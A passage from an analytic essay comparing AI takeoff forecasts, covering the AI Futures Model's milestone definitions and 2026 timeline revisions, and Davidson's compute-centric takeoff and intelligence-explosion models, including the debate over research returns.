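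## The AI Futures Model: the same authors redraw the line

In December 2025 the forecasters behind AI 2027 merged their two forecasts, one for when an AI coder would arrive and one for what would follow, into a single model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the superhuman coder in December 2031 at its median settings, while the older forecast had January 2027. The forecasters also introduced easier milestones, but these explain none of the five-year delay, because they measured it using the old superhuman coder.

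### The new milestones

The headline milestone is now the automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. An AI qualifies if a present-day company could lose all its human coders, give the AI 5% of its compute, and still code as fast as it would with the human coders and no AI. The superhuman coder had the same share of compute, but it had to match the company's best coder with 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers.

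The AI Futures Model drops both 30-fold requirements from the definition of a superhuman AI researcher. Using 1% of the company's compute, the AI must match the research taste that the human researchers would have if they were all as skilled as the best one. It must also qualify as an automated coder using 5% of the compute. The compute allowance for taste is smaller because companies currently spend more human labor on coding than on choosing experiments.

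The superintelligent researcher is still ahead of the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median, but the authors now measure that gap in standard deviations. If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, a superintelligent one is nine above. In a normal distribution, about one person in ten billion billion reaches that level, so we can't learn from observing people how much better such a researcher's experiments would be.

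The AI Futures Model also adds a milestone that extends beyond research. Top-human-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Given three months and the resources of a large technology company, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It only has to be able to do any tenth of those jobs at once, using half of the country's AI computing. Superintelligence must do the same range of work far better than the best human.

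### Passing the new test and failing the old one

Suppose a company employs 1,000 coders and trains a model that takes so much compute to run that 5% of the company's chips can support only 1,000 copies. Each copy codes about as well and as fast as the company's average coder. The model also has excellent research taste. With 1% of the chips, it can choose experiments as well as a research staff made up entirely of copies of the company's best researcher.

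The company could lose all of its coders without slowing down, so the model is an automated coder. With its research taste, it is also a superhuman AI researcher under the new definition, but under AI 2027's definitions it would not even be a superhuman coder. Qualifying would require 30,000 copies, each as good as the company's best coder and 30 times as fast, so the model falls short by a factor of at least 900 in coding labor.

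AI 2027 gave the superhuman researcher a progress multiplier of 25, but that number doesn't apply to the new milestone of the same name. The AI in this example adds no more coding labor than the staff already supplied. It does choose better experiments, but Lifland estimated in the new model that the best researcher's choices are worth 3.7 times the median researcher's. That would be a large gain, but much smaller than 25.

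A real system probably wouldn't pass so narrowly on every count, because AI tends to become fast and cheap at some coding tasks long before it can do others at all. But the definition sets a minimum, and a forecast that measures takeoff from that minimum will give a longer takeoff than one that measures it from 900 times the labor.

### Three stages, and what drives them

The first stage ends with the automated coder. To predict when it will arrive, the AI Futures Model uses METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model extrapolates the horizon at 80% success to a rough guess of the length at which an AI could replace the coding staff. It then adjusts for slower growth in compute and staff, for AI's own contribution to research, and for the chance that each doubling of the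 horizon comes more easily than the last. The authors favor the last adjustment because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches.

A METR researcher warned in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that the single number governing this adjustment could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo found that replacing the adjustment with steady doubling, while keeping his other settings, delayed the predicted arrival by five years, to 2034. Neither change alters the definition of an automated coder. A forecaster can define the milestone clearly and still have very little idea when it will arrive if the available measurements only loosely track it.

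In the second stage, AI's research taste catches up with that of the best human researcher. This happens quickly if the first automated coder already has good taste, if taste improves fast, and if automated coding speeds up research a lot. The third stage runs from there to superintelligence.

The same equations apply throughout. Coding labor and experiment compute determine how many experiments a company can run, and research taste determines how much it gains from each one. Once AI supplies almost unlimited coding, compute limits the number of experiments, and better taste adds more than better coding. METR's simpler model does not separate taste from coding, so its author presents it as a forecast of when milestones will arrive, not of how fast progress will go afterwards.

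The AI 2027 takeoff forecast held the supply of chips fixed, whereas the AI Futures Model lets it grow along a path that the authors set in advance. AI in the model cannot design a better chip, build a factory sooner or enlarge the economy that pays for it, because the model leaves out hardware research, chip production and the wider economy. Data is not a separate input either, and the authors implicitly assume that it improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland guesses that modeling data would delay the automated coder a bit, and that modeling hardware and the economy would shorten the slower takeoffs.

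### Where the five years came from

The authors attribute the move from January 2027 to December 2031 to four changes.

| Change | Approximate delay | Does it move the boundary? |
|---|---|---|
| New parameter estimates | 1 year | No. More than half comes from slower growth in the 80% time horizon than they had assumed |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years | No. They corrected how much a given amount of help achieves, and lowered their estimate of the help |
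| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year | No. The inputs are the same but grow less |
| Experiment compute as an input to software progress | 1 year | Yes. The old timelines model counted only labor |

The two-year item combines two corrections. One is for diminishing returns, which the authors had not properly allowed for in the old timelines model. There, AI that permanently doubled research effort would also permanently double the growth rate of software. Under the growth equation that most of these models share, the growth rate doubles at first and then falls back as ideas become harder to find.

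The old model also overestimated the speedup from early AI. It assumed that an AI halfway to the superhuman coder in orders of magnitude of effective compute would also be halfway to the coder's multiplier on a logarithmic scale. If the coder's multiplier is 5 and today's is 1, the halfway point is about 2.2. The new model has much lower multipliers before the superhuman coder. A bug accounted for about half of the difference, and an optimistic choice of interpolation for the rest.

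Adding experiment compute is the only revision that clearly changes what the forecast includes, and it explains about a fifth of the delay. The revised projections of compute and staff come closest to a second such change because they also concern inputs, but the authors only changed how fast those inputs would grow. The split is approximate. Early AI coders help less once experiments need chips, so some of the two years could also be due to adding experiment compute. The total delay also depends on which version of the old model is used for comparison. The version in which the time horizon doubles at a steady rate gave September 2028, which shrinks the delay to 3.25 years.

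### The taste-only singularity

The AI Futures Model uses the term "taste-only singularity" for progress that keeps accelerating after full automation through better research taste alone, with no additional chips and no improvement in coding. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, which leads to a better AI with even better taste, but good ideas also become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough to more than offset that difficulty, each doubling of the research speed-up takes less time than the last.

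They summarize the result in a ratio b, the length of one doubling divided by the length of the doubling before it. In AI 2027, where the returns to software research r did the same job, the relation was

b = 2^(1/r − 1)

and b came to about 0.7. With Lifland's median parameters, the corresponding calculation in the new model is

b = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. This is what an r of about 0.79 would give in the older formula, well below the threshold of 1. Starting from a first doubling of six months, ten doublings would take 19 months with the old ratio and 13 years with the new one.

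The authors are far from sure of the 1.2. In 38% of their simulations doublings get faster, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in AI 2027. Three estimates determine b: how much more valuable the best researcher's experiments are than the median researcher's, how quickly AI gains taste as effective compute grows, and how quickly ideas run out. The authors attribute most of the change since AI 2027 to the second estimate. They had no direct measurements of how quickly AI gains taste, so they estimated it from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on various other measures. Taste may progress differently, because companies can score many skills automatically and train on the results, but the value of a research direction might not be clear for months.

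Even without a taste-only singularity, takeoff can be fairly quick, because the chip supply keeps growing and coding still helps a little. With Lifland's parameters, the model gives a 26% chance of superintelligence within one year of the automated coder and 43% within three years. He uses his own judgment to adjust for what the model leaves out, which raises these figures to 30% and 60%. The three-year figure rises more mainly because the model omits hardware research, chip production and general economic automation, which might need a year or more to matter.

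Growth in chips also gives the new model fewer very fast takeoffs and fewer very slow ones than AI 2027. In AI 2027, only better software could sustain the acceleration, so superintelligence arrived either soon or perhaps not for generations. The new model still gives a 38% chance that the step from superhuman coder to superintelligence will be as fast as AI 2027's median. The share of simulations with faster doublings is also 38%, but the match is a coincidence.

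Simulations in which the superhuman coder arrives sooner also tend to have a faster takeoff. Among those that reach it in 2027, 35% have a b below AI 2027's, about twice the share in all simulations. The authors built in some of this correlation by assuming that if coding ability improves quickly, taste probably does too. Kokotajlo isn't sure the correlation is right, because if the automated coder came late, companies would have accumulated far more chips by then, which could make takeoff extremely fast.

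### Two revisions in 2026

The authors have since brought their forecasts for the automated coder forward twice.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April update | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cited faster growth in METR's time horizons. Both Kokotajlo and Lifland had assumed a doubling time of 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now put it at 4 and Lifland at 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four months per doubling, this cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months, which is perhaps a third of the change in his median. He changed his guess about which score on METR's tests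 corresponds to an automated coder and kept the definition the same, but the effect on the date is the same as if he had relaxed the definition.

The weakness of that link led the authors to look for other measures. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two, the leading AI company's revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes its software engineers. They gave uplift the most weight. In their simplest version, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at the automated coder. The wait is then

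5 × log2((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028. In the full model, the median uplift at that milestone is 32, and putting 32 in the formula adds less than four months. The date is much less sensitive to this threshold than to the assumptions about time horizon. The estimate of present uplift is weaker, since it depends partly on what employees report. In one METR study, the measured speed-up was only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought these figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

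The system only has to match the present coding staff, but the required uplift is 20 because the two measures use different comparisons. The definition compares AI alone with people alone, while uplift compares people and AI together with people alone. When AI can only just manage the hardest coding tasks, it already does the others very quickly, and people can spend their time on the hard ones. The April and August updates describe the automated coder as the point at which a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to code. On these figures, a company that laid them off at that point would fall from 20 times its unaided speed to about its unaided speed. Giving up AI would slow it just as much, so it would have good reason to keep both.

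A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's August post objected to using uplift this way. Uplift multiplies the work of human coders, so the product is zero if there are none, and uplift can't show that AI is able to work without them. The authors address this with an assumption about how coding tasks vary in difficulty. If a few tasks take much longer to automate than the others, companies could see an uplift of 20 long before they could do without engineers.

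The three measures gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The measures are not fully independent, because the same three people chose the parameters for all of them, and Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his. The authors' distributions also remain very wide. Halstead's median was January 2029, and Lifland left a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive after October 2070.

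They also changed the takeoff half of the model to include the time needed to train a new AI model before a company can benefit from better algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. In his personal forecast, Halstead added a 25% chance of unknown delays that would stretch any takeoff to at least six months. He also capped the length of many slow takeoffs to allow for AI improving hardware. Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI gains taste, which pushes toward faster takeoff, after seeing a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. According to Halstead, its preliminary results put Claude Opus 5 level with expert humans, though on tasks with checkable answers.

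Since the August update, all of the dates are conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, a condition the earlier forecasts had left vague. The forecast does not apply if a government stops a training run or a company requires human approval for each new model.

### November 2026: the researcher in 2027

On November 10, less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think the superhuman researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. They say the superhuman researcher arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best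 human researchers without AI. As with the coder, a company could reach that point and still do better with both.

Their main reason was METR's investigation of Anthropic, which estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in the past. METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives METR's central estimate as about 1.9. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would raise the pace to 1.7 times its old level, the figure that Lifland and colleagues use. They place this speedup five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, whereas in August they had judged reality to be moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed.

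The 1.7 figure covers all AI progress, so it differs from AI 2027's progress multiplier, which covers only software. If software supplies half of normal progress, as AI 2027 assumed, software progress would have to be 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues add that such a speedup takes much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

They then estimated when the superhuman researcher would arrive. Extending the recent improvement in research taste along a straight line gives July or September 2027, and extending employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Neither method accounts for further acceleration from automation. They also used the AI Futures Model, keeping only the simulations that match an acceleration of 1.7 in November. The median arrival date in those simulations is February 2027, or later if they must also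 match an acceleration of 1.2 in May.

The February date deserves the least trust. Even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings, the model's probability of an acceleration of 1.7 by November was below 4%. Filtering keeps the few simulations that matched that number, but they may have matched it for the wrong reasons. The authors looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion. They also published quickly and warned that the modeling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn their main conclusions.

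METR's estimate is uncertain too. It relies on an internal Anthropic score that combines many tests, and *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that other assumptions about the tests' difficulty give acceleration factors from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, AI would be contributing almost nothing. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't check whether a shortage of experiment compute is likely to stop the acceleration.

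Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's findings, but *Quickly, There's No Time* still puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Ramez Naam rejects the whole approach in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in everyday research than the benchmarks suggest. From June to October, the length of real tasks that AI could do at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

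Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, and METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they describe. They also measure different things, since most of the tests in Anthropic's score have clear goals and checkable results, while Naam's data come from the untidy work that employees hand to AI. An automated coder would have to do both kinds of work, as the staff it replaces do.

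## Davidson's models: research on software, with or without hardware

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) presents an older model that includes the chip research and the wider economy that the AI Futures Model leaves out. Davidson used it to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of the world's cognitive work to being able to do all of it, and his median was about three years. In later papers for the research organization Forethought, he and several coauthors narrowed the question. They assume that AI already does all the research on AI software and ask what would happen next, at first with no new chips.

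### What counts as automating a task

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. This covers nearly all office work and the thinking in manual jobs, such as a plumber working out where a leak is coming from, but not physical actions like turning the wrench. He weights tasks by their economic value in 2020, so 20% of cognitive tasks means a fifth of their total value rather than a fifth of their number.

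AI can "readily" perform a task if organizations would profit from adapting their software and routines to use it, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. It can readily *automate* the task if there is also enough computing power to run a copy of the AI for every person who does the task now. Neither definition requires anyone to actually adopt the AI. An AI that could take over a fifth of the world's paid cognitive work would pass the 20% milestone even if regulation kept every company from using it. Davidson expects AI's actual impact to grow more slowly than its abilities, unless very capable AI itself removes the obstacles to adoption.

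At the 20% milestone, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy. Workers receive about half of the world's $100 trillion output, and 20% of that half is $10 trillion. Davidson concedes that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. AI might reach 5% through a single success such as self-driving cars, and at 50% it might already have transformed the economy. In 2023 he estimated that AI was below 1%.

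Davidson defines both the start and end of this takeoff by how much of the economy's cognitive work AI can do, not by how much AI research it can do. AI could get much of the way to 20% by automating bookkeeping and customer service. But Davidson assumes that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the average task, so by the time AI can do 20% of the economy's cognitive work, it might be able to do 40% of the work in AI research.

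### The 10,000-fold gap

The length of takeoff depends on how much harder it is to build AI for all cognitive tasks, which is what Davidson means by AGI, than AI for 20% of them. He measures the difference by the effective compute needed for training. His best guess for this FLOP gap is a factor of 10,000, and he considers anything from 10 to 100 million plausible. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. GATE later reused the gap in its own model of the economy.)

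| Evidence | Gap it suggests |
|---|---|
| Likely cost of training AGI, and the limits of AI in 2023 | Less than 1 billion |
| Improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 | About 100,000 |
| Brain size and intelligence | About 100 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Smaller than it would otherwise be |
| Long tasks might need long training examples | More than 100,000 |

OpenAI used about 300 times as much compute to train GPT-3 as GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might take AI from doing 20% of tasks to doing all of them, which would take about 100,000 times as much compute (300 × 300). His estimate from brains uses data suggesting that a 10% larger brain adds about 5 IQ points. A brain ten times as large would then add about 120 points, which he thinks is enough to cross the same gap. A model ten times as large might need 100 times as much training compute.

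The last two rows have opposite implications for how much AI must improve to go from doing a fifth of the work to doing all of it. If companies have to reorganize a whole job before AI can do any of it, AI that is good enough for a fifth of the work may already be almost good enough for the rest. But AI might learn some tasks from examples that last seconds and others only from examples that last months, and a month is more than 100,000 times as long as ten seconds.

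Davidson calls this evidence weak, and the comparison with brains seems the weakest part. It treats intelligence as a single scale, but computers have always been far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. The more uneven AI's abilities are, the earlier it can automate the easiest fifth of the work and the wider the gap becomes.

### Three production functions and a feedback loop

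Davidson's Full Takeoff Model divides the world into three activities: producing goods and services, improving chips, and improving AI software. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives each activity a production function, an equation that calculates output from capital, human labor, effective compute and the level of automation. All three functions assume a constant elasticity of substitution between tasks.

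At each short time step, the simulation calculates the effective compute of the largest training run by multiplying software efficiency, computation per dollar, and dollars spent. The result determines which tasks AI can perform. Davidson's best guess is that AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks after a training run of 10^32 FLOP using 2020 algorithms, and all of them after 10^36. AI then takes over the tasks it can do, and people move to the others. This speeds up research, which improves software and chips, and a larger economy pays for a larger training run at the next step.

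If AI automates a share x of the tasks in one of these activities, output rises by a factor between

1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)^3

The lower figure comes from people moving to the tasks that remain. When AI takes over half of the tasks, twice as many people can work on each of the others, so output doubles. The upper figure assumes an unlimited supply of AI workers and is 8 when x is one half. Its formula is the same as for the ceiling in Tadepalli's model, but with an elasticity of two thirds instead of 0.61. At 20% automation, the two figures are only 1.25 and about 2, so AI speeds up research modestly when takeoff begins and much more near the end.

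The number of machines also limits output, because neither people nor AI can do the machines' part of the work. Davidson makes what he calls a wild guess that with unlimited AGI but no more machines than before, the economy would grow about sixfold and chip research would go about 100 times faster. In software research, the computing power for experiments is a similar limit, so the Full Takeoff Model includes it and lets AI increase its supply.

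Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research has doubled computation per dollar about five times, while each doubling for software research has doubled software efficiency only about 1.25 times. But cumulative spending on chip research is slow to double because decades of past spending have made it so large. If annual spending began to grow at 17% a year instead of 5%, it would take about eight years for the cumulative total to be growing at even 10% a year.

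Spending on research and training grows much faster after a point that Davidson calls "wake up", when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks and investors see what it is worth. He admits that this is a crude substitute for modeling what investors want.

### A takeoff of three years, or a little more

The estimate of three years is the last of several, and the differences between them show how much each part of the model contributes.

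| Calculation | Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, no help from AI | 8 years |
| Full model, no help from AI | 12 years |
| Full model, with help from AI | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations | 2.9 years |

The simple calculation divides the gap by the speed of progress. Effective compute grows tenfold about every two years, so a 10,000-fold gap takes about eight years to close. The full model adds delays and bottlenecks, and then AI's contribution to progress cuts the time by a factor of about 2.5.

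The simulations draw each input at random from a range. They give a shorter median takeoff for two reasons. First, Davidson discarded combinations of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research, which lowered the median gap from 10,000 to about 2,000. Second, some simulations make AI research much easier to automate than other work. One simulation in ten gives a takeoff of less than 0.8 years, and one in ten gives more than 12.5 years.

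*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a slightly longer median of 3.6 years. Epoch AI programmed the model and ran the simulations. Its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the model as still under development, so the two medians may come from different versions.

The same simulations also give a median of 4.3 years from 20% to 100% of the tasks in software and hardware research. This is longer than the median for the whole economy, even though the research tasks are easier to automate. AI reaches 20% of research tasks earlier, while progress is still slow and mostly driven by humans, so this period includes slow years that the measure for the whole economy leaves out. The choice of tasks changes the result by almost half, although the simulated events are identical.

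### Dates from 2023, and faster inputs since

In 2023 the model's median date for AI that could readily automate all cognitive work was 2043, or 2045 according to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*. Both dates depend on a guess that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take around 10^36 FLOP, about 300 billion times more than the largest training runs at the time. This guess affects the length of takeoff more than any other input does. When Davidson ran the simulations with a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP, which some of his readers found more plausible, the median date moved to 2033 and takeoff shortened to 1.7 years.

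Some of the other inputs now look too low. The model had world spending on AI chips doubling every three years once investors recognised AI's potential. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) notes that Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every twelve months. It also cites an estimate that the effective compute used for training had been growing tenfold each year. On a logarithmic scale, that is about twice as fast as in Davidson's simple calculation, which assumes no help from AI.

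The largest training run that Davidson mentioned in 2023 used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. At the faster growth rate of tenfold a year, effective compute would reach 10^31 FLOP in late 2029 and 10^36 in late 2034, with no further acceleration from AI. Crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take four years instead of eight, or about 1.6 years if AI's help shortened it by the same factor of 2.5. These are extrapolations, not a new run of the model, and they assume that companies can keep increasing their spending at the recent rate, but they suggest that the 2043 and 2045 dates are now mainly of historical interest.

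### Harder AGI, earlier investment

Surprisingly, if AGI stays equally difficult to build and the gap gets wider, the model predicts that AGI arrives sooner. A wider gap means that AI able to do 20% of tasks is easier to build, so it comes earlier and has longer to speed up the research that leads to AGI. For a given AGI difficulty, a slower takeoff therefore starts much earlier and also finishes earlier.

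One critic found that raising the compute requirement for the hardest tasks 1,000-fold, while keeping the requirement for 20% of tasks the same, makes investors in the model recognize AI's potential about two and a half years earlier. This is strange because the change should have no effect on when AI can do the easiest tasks.

The critic traced the cause to the code. The program lowers the compute requirement in steps, each by a factor equal to the seventh root of the gap. AI for 20% of tasks is seven steps below AGI, and AI for 5% of tasks is nine and a half steps below. Widening the gap makes every step larger, including the steps below 20%. With AGI at 10^36 FLOP and a gap of 10^4, AI for 5% of tasks needs about 4 × 10^30 FLOP. With AGI at 10^39 FLOP and a gap of 10^7, it needs only about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Raising the requirement for the late tasks has therefore cut the requirement for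 the early ones by a factor of about twelve.

In comments on a draft of the critique, Davidson replied that if tasks above 20% are close together in difficulty, those below 20% probably are too. That is a reason to link the two ranges, but the program links them rigidly, so a forecaster with separate evidence about easy and hard tasks cannot enter it. When the critic rewrote the code to separate them, takeoff in the example above lengthened from 8.6 years to 11. An error of this size matters much less than the uncertainty about the gap itself. The rigid link distorts the model's account of the early stages, and of when investment starts to rise quickly, more than it distorts the length of takeoff.

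In the model, slower takeoff means earlier AGI if the gap changes while everything else stays the same. A deeper objection is that whatever makes takeoff slow in reality, such as a shortage of good training data for the harder tasks, might also discourage investors and delay AGI. The equations don't rule this out, so the conclusion is only a hypothesis about the real world.

The fixed list of 2020 tasks is also a problem because automation could create new kinds of work that AI can't do. An AI could then do everything on the list without having automated the economy. Davidson responds by including future tasks when estimating the compute needed for AGI, and by assuming that automated tasks matter less. The critic replied that the compute requirement would then depend on how long takeoff lasts, which is what the model is supposed to predict. A definition limited to AI research has a milder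 version of this problem. Research changes too, but a company can at least list the work it needs done now.

### Starting the clock at full automation

Davidson's 2023 work covered what follows AGI in less detail, but his best guess was that superintelligence would arrive within a year, mostly because so many AI researchers could work on software. A rough calculation from the same project shows why. If 20,000 good researchers double software efficiency in two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Suppose good ideas become so scarce that, by the time AGI exists, a doubling takes 100 times as many researcher-years, or 4 million. A company that has just trained AGI might be able to run 100 million copies on a tenth of its training chips, which would supply 4 million researcher-years in about two weeks. The published estimate is more conservative, at around a month. Both figures assume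 that 100 million researchers would get in each other's way no more than 20,000 do and would not run short of chips for experiments.

Eth and Davidson (2025) examine this stage separately in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They start with a system that does all of AI research and development, which Forethought describes as the whole cycle from formulating research questions and designing experiments to building, testing and refining new AI systems. The system needn't be able to do the rest of the economy's work, so it could exist well before AGI in the sense used in 2023. It has to do much more than AI 2027's superhuman coder, which leaves the choice of experiments to people.

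Eth and Davidson then ask whether such a system could set off accelerating progress without more chips. Their question leaves out investment, economic growth and chip research, as well as the years of partial automation that make up most of the 2023 takeoff. Only the closed loop remains, so the answer depends mainly on r. They find, based on past improvements in AI algorithms, that better software could add research effort faster than the research gets harder.

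Eth and Davidson also consider two obstacles that r alone doesn't capture. Training a new model from scratch takes months, however clever the researchers are, and testing new algorithms often takes a lot of computation. They think there are ways around both. Better algorithms have reduced the computation needed for training runs and experiments in the past, and if that continues, the same chips can run more experiments and finish each training run sooner. This shows that an explosion is possible, but not that the computation needed for experiments would fall fast enough. Companies have also often used such gains to train larger models rather than to finish sooner.

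### Adding chip design and chip factories

AI could also work on chips. Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops that could form as AI takes over more of the supply chain: better software, better chip designs and manufacturing methods, and robots that build and run chip factories. The figures in the table are cumulative, so each row includes the loops above it.

| Loop added | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
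|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All research at AI companies | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | All research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to update factories and make new chips | 75% | 10^18 |
| Chip production | All labor in building and running chip factories, including mining | Years to build a factory | 90% | 10^23 |

Software would probably come first because its delays are shorter. Within months, a better algorithm can improve the AI that does the research, or sooner if it needs no new training run. A better chip design is of little use until factories have made many of the chips, and at the recent rate of production it would take about a year to make as many chips as already exist. Software research is also likely to be automated earlier, because AI companies can observe their own work and generate their own training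 data, while much of the knowledge in chip manufacturing passes from one specialist to another without being written down.

Each added feedback loop makes acceleration more likely. Suppose that doubling cumulative research effort gives only 0.8 doublings of software efficiency. Progress from software alone then slows, because 0.8 is below the threshold of 1. If the same doubling of effort in chip research gives one doubling of chip performance, the number of AI researchers that can run rises by a combined 1.8 doublings, well past the threshold. Davidson and colleagues think that chip research alone has about a 65% chance of sustaining acceleration. The fivefold return in the 2023 model supports this view, but it counted spending on equipment as well as on researchers, so the return to thinking alone must be lower.

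Robot factories start very close to the threshold. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and chips, which is a return of exactly 1, and any improvement in the robots' design raises the return. Scarce raw materials would lower it, though Davidson and colleagues note that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. Their odds assume no regulation, conflict or other human obstacle, so the real chance of acceleration is lower in every row. They call the numbers very rough, and Forethought explains the reasoning behind them qualitatively.

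The loops also differ in how far they can go. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the first AI as good as top human experts might need 100,000 times as much computation to train as a person uses in learning. They guess that software could eliminate that disadvantage and then improve on the brain by another factor of 10 million, which gives the 10^12 in the table. (Their summary has 10^13.) If every 1,000-fold increase in effective compute still brings an improvement like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, as it has recently, software alone could bring four more such improvements. Chip technology would add two, and chip production at least two more.

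The software limit is especially speculative because it is based largely on expert estimates of how much better than a brain a learning machine could be. Davidson has agreed with a reader that he used too narrow a range for this limit in his later simulations of a software explosion, and so gave too little weight to the most dramatic outcomes.

A forecast that includes hardware can therefore show a slower takeoff but more total progress. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, software improves about 1,000-fold in a rapid burst and then stalls. Better chips and new factories then restart progress, which is slow at first because of the long delays but eventually becomes extremely fast. A forecaster who counted only software would conclude that the takeoff had failed, and would miss the later progress that comes from the rest of the supply chain.

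### The dispute over r

For software alone, most of the disagreement is about the value of r. The 2023 model used 1.25, but that figure measures the return on all spending and assumes, cautiously, that the efficiency of software for training AGI doubles every 2.5 years. If it doubled every year, the same method would give about 3. Davidson put r at about 2 at one point, and in 2025 he and Tom Houlden lowered it to 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The 2025 figure counts only cognitive labor as the input.

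Forecasters also disagree about what to measure as research output. One approach holds capability fixed and measures how much less compute is needed to reach it, as in the 700-fold saving on GPT-2's score. Such savings are easy to measure, but they don't capture discoveries that create new capabilities. For example, a method that teaches a model to work on a problem for a week may not reduce the compute needed to match GPT-2.

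Alternatively, a forecaster can fix the compute and measure how much more capable a model becomes. This is closer to what matters in a takeoff, because a company with a fixed stock of chips would use better algorithms to build better AI researchers as well as more of them. But capability has no natural unit, so the forecaster has to decide how many doublings a smarter researcher counts as. Davidson and Houlden began with efficiency and adjusted for other kinds of progress. AI 2027 measures ability by its progress multiplier.

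AI 2027's r is higher than 1.2 on any reading, but its authors' accounts of it don't agree. The original takeoff forecast implies a value of about 4, while they later reported 2.77 and 1.56. The later values fit the forecast's own gaps. Between the superhuman and the superintelligent researcher, cumulative research grows from 15 years to 34 and the multiplier rises tenfold, so

r = ln(10) / ln(34/15) ≈ 2.8

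From there to full superintelligence, cumulative research grows to 129 years and the multiplier rises eightfold, which gives a value of 1.56. These values reflect the forecast's assumptions better than 4 does, because they reproduce the gaps that determine the predicted speed.

Suppose AI takes over all software research, the first doubling of efficiency takes a month, and r stays constant. The growth equation then gives the following times for ten doublings, an improvement of about 1,000-fold.

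| r | Where the value comes from | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range | About 1,500 years |
| 0.79 | AI Futures Model, Lifland's settings | 26 months |
| 1.2 | Davidson and Houlden's central estimate | 6.3 months |
| 1.56 | AI 2027, last gap | 4.2 months |
| 2 | Davidson's earlier estimate | 3.3 months |
| 2.77 | AI 2027, gap before the last | 2.8 months |
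| 4 | AI 2027, original forecast | 2.5 months |

Most of the dispute between Davidson and AI 2027 concerns values of r above 1, where the exact value makes surprisingly little difference. Raising r from 1.2 to 4 saves less than four months, and much of that saving might never appear if each new model still takes three months to train. But lowering r from 1.2 to 0.79 adds twenty months, and lowering it to 0.4 rules out an explosion.

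Epoch AI's estimates for several areas of AI range from 0.8 to 3.5, on both sides of the threshold, so they don't settle whether it is met. The estimates also come from years in which researchers had many more chips to work with each year, whereas a software explosion on fixed hardware would happen without that growth.

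## GATE: research as spending in an automated economy

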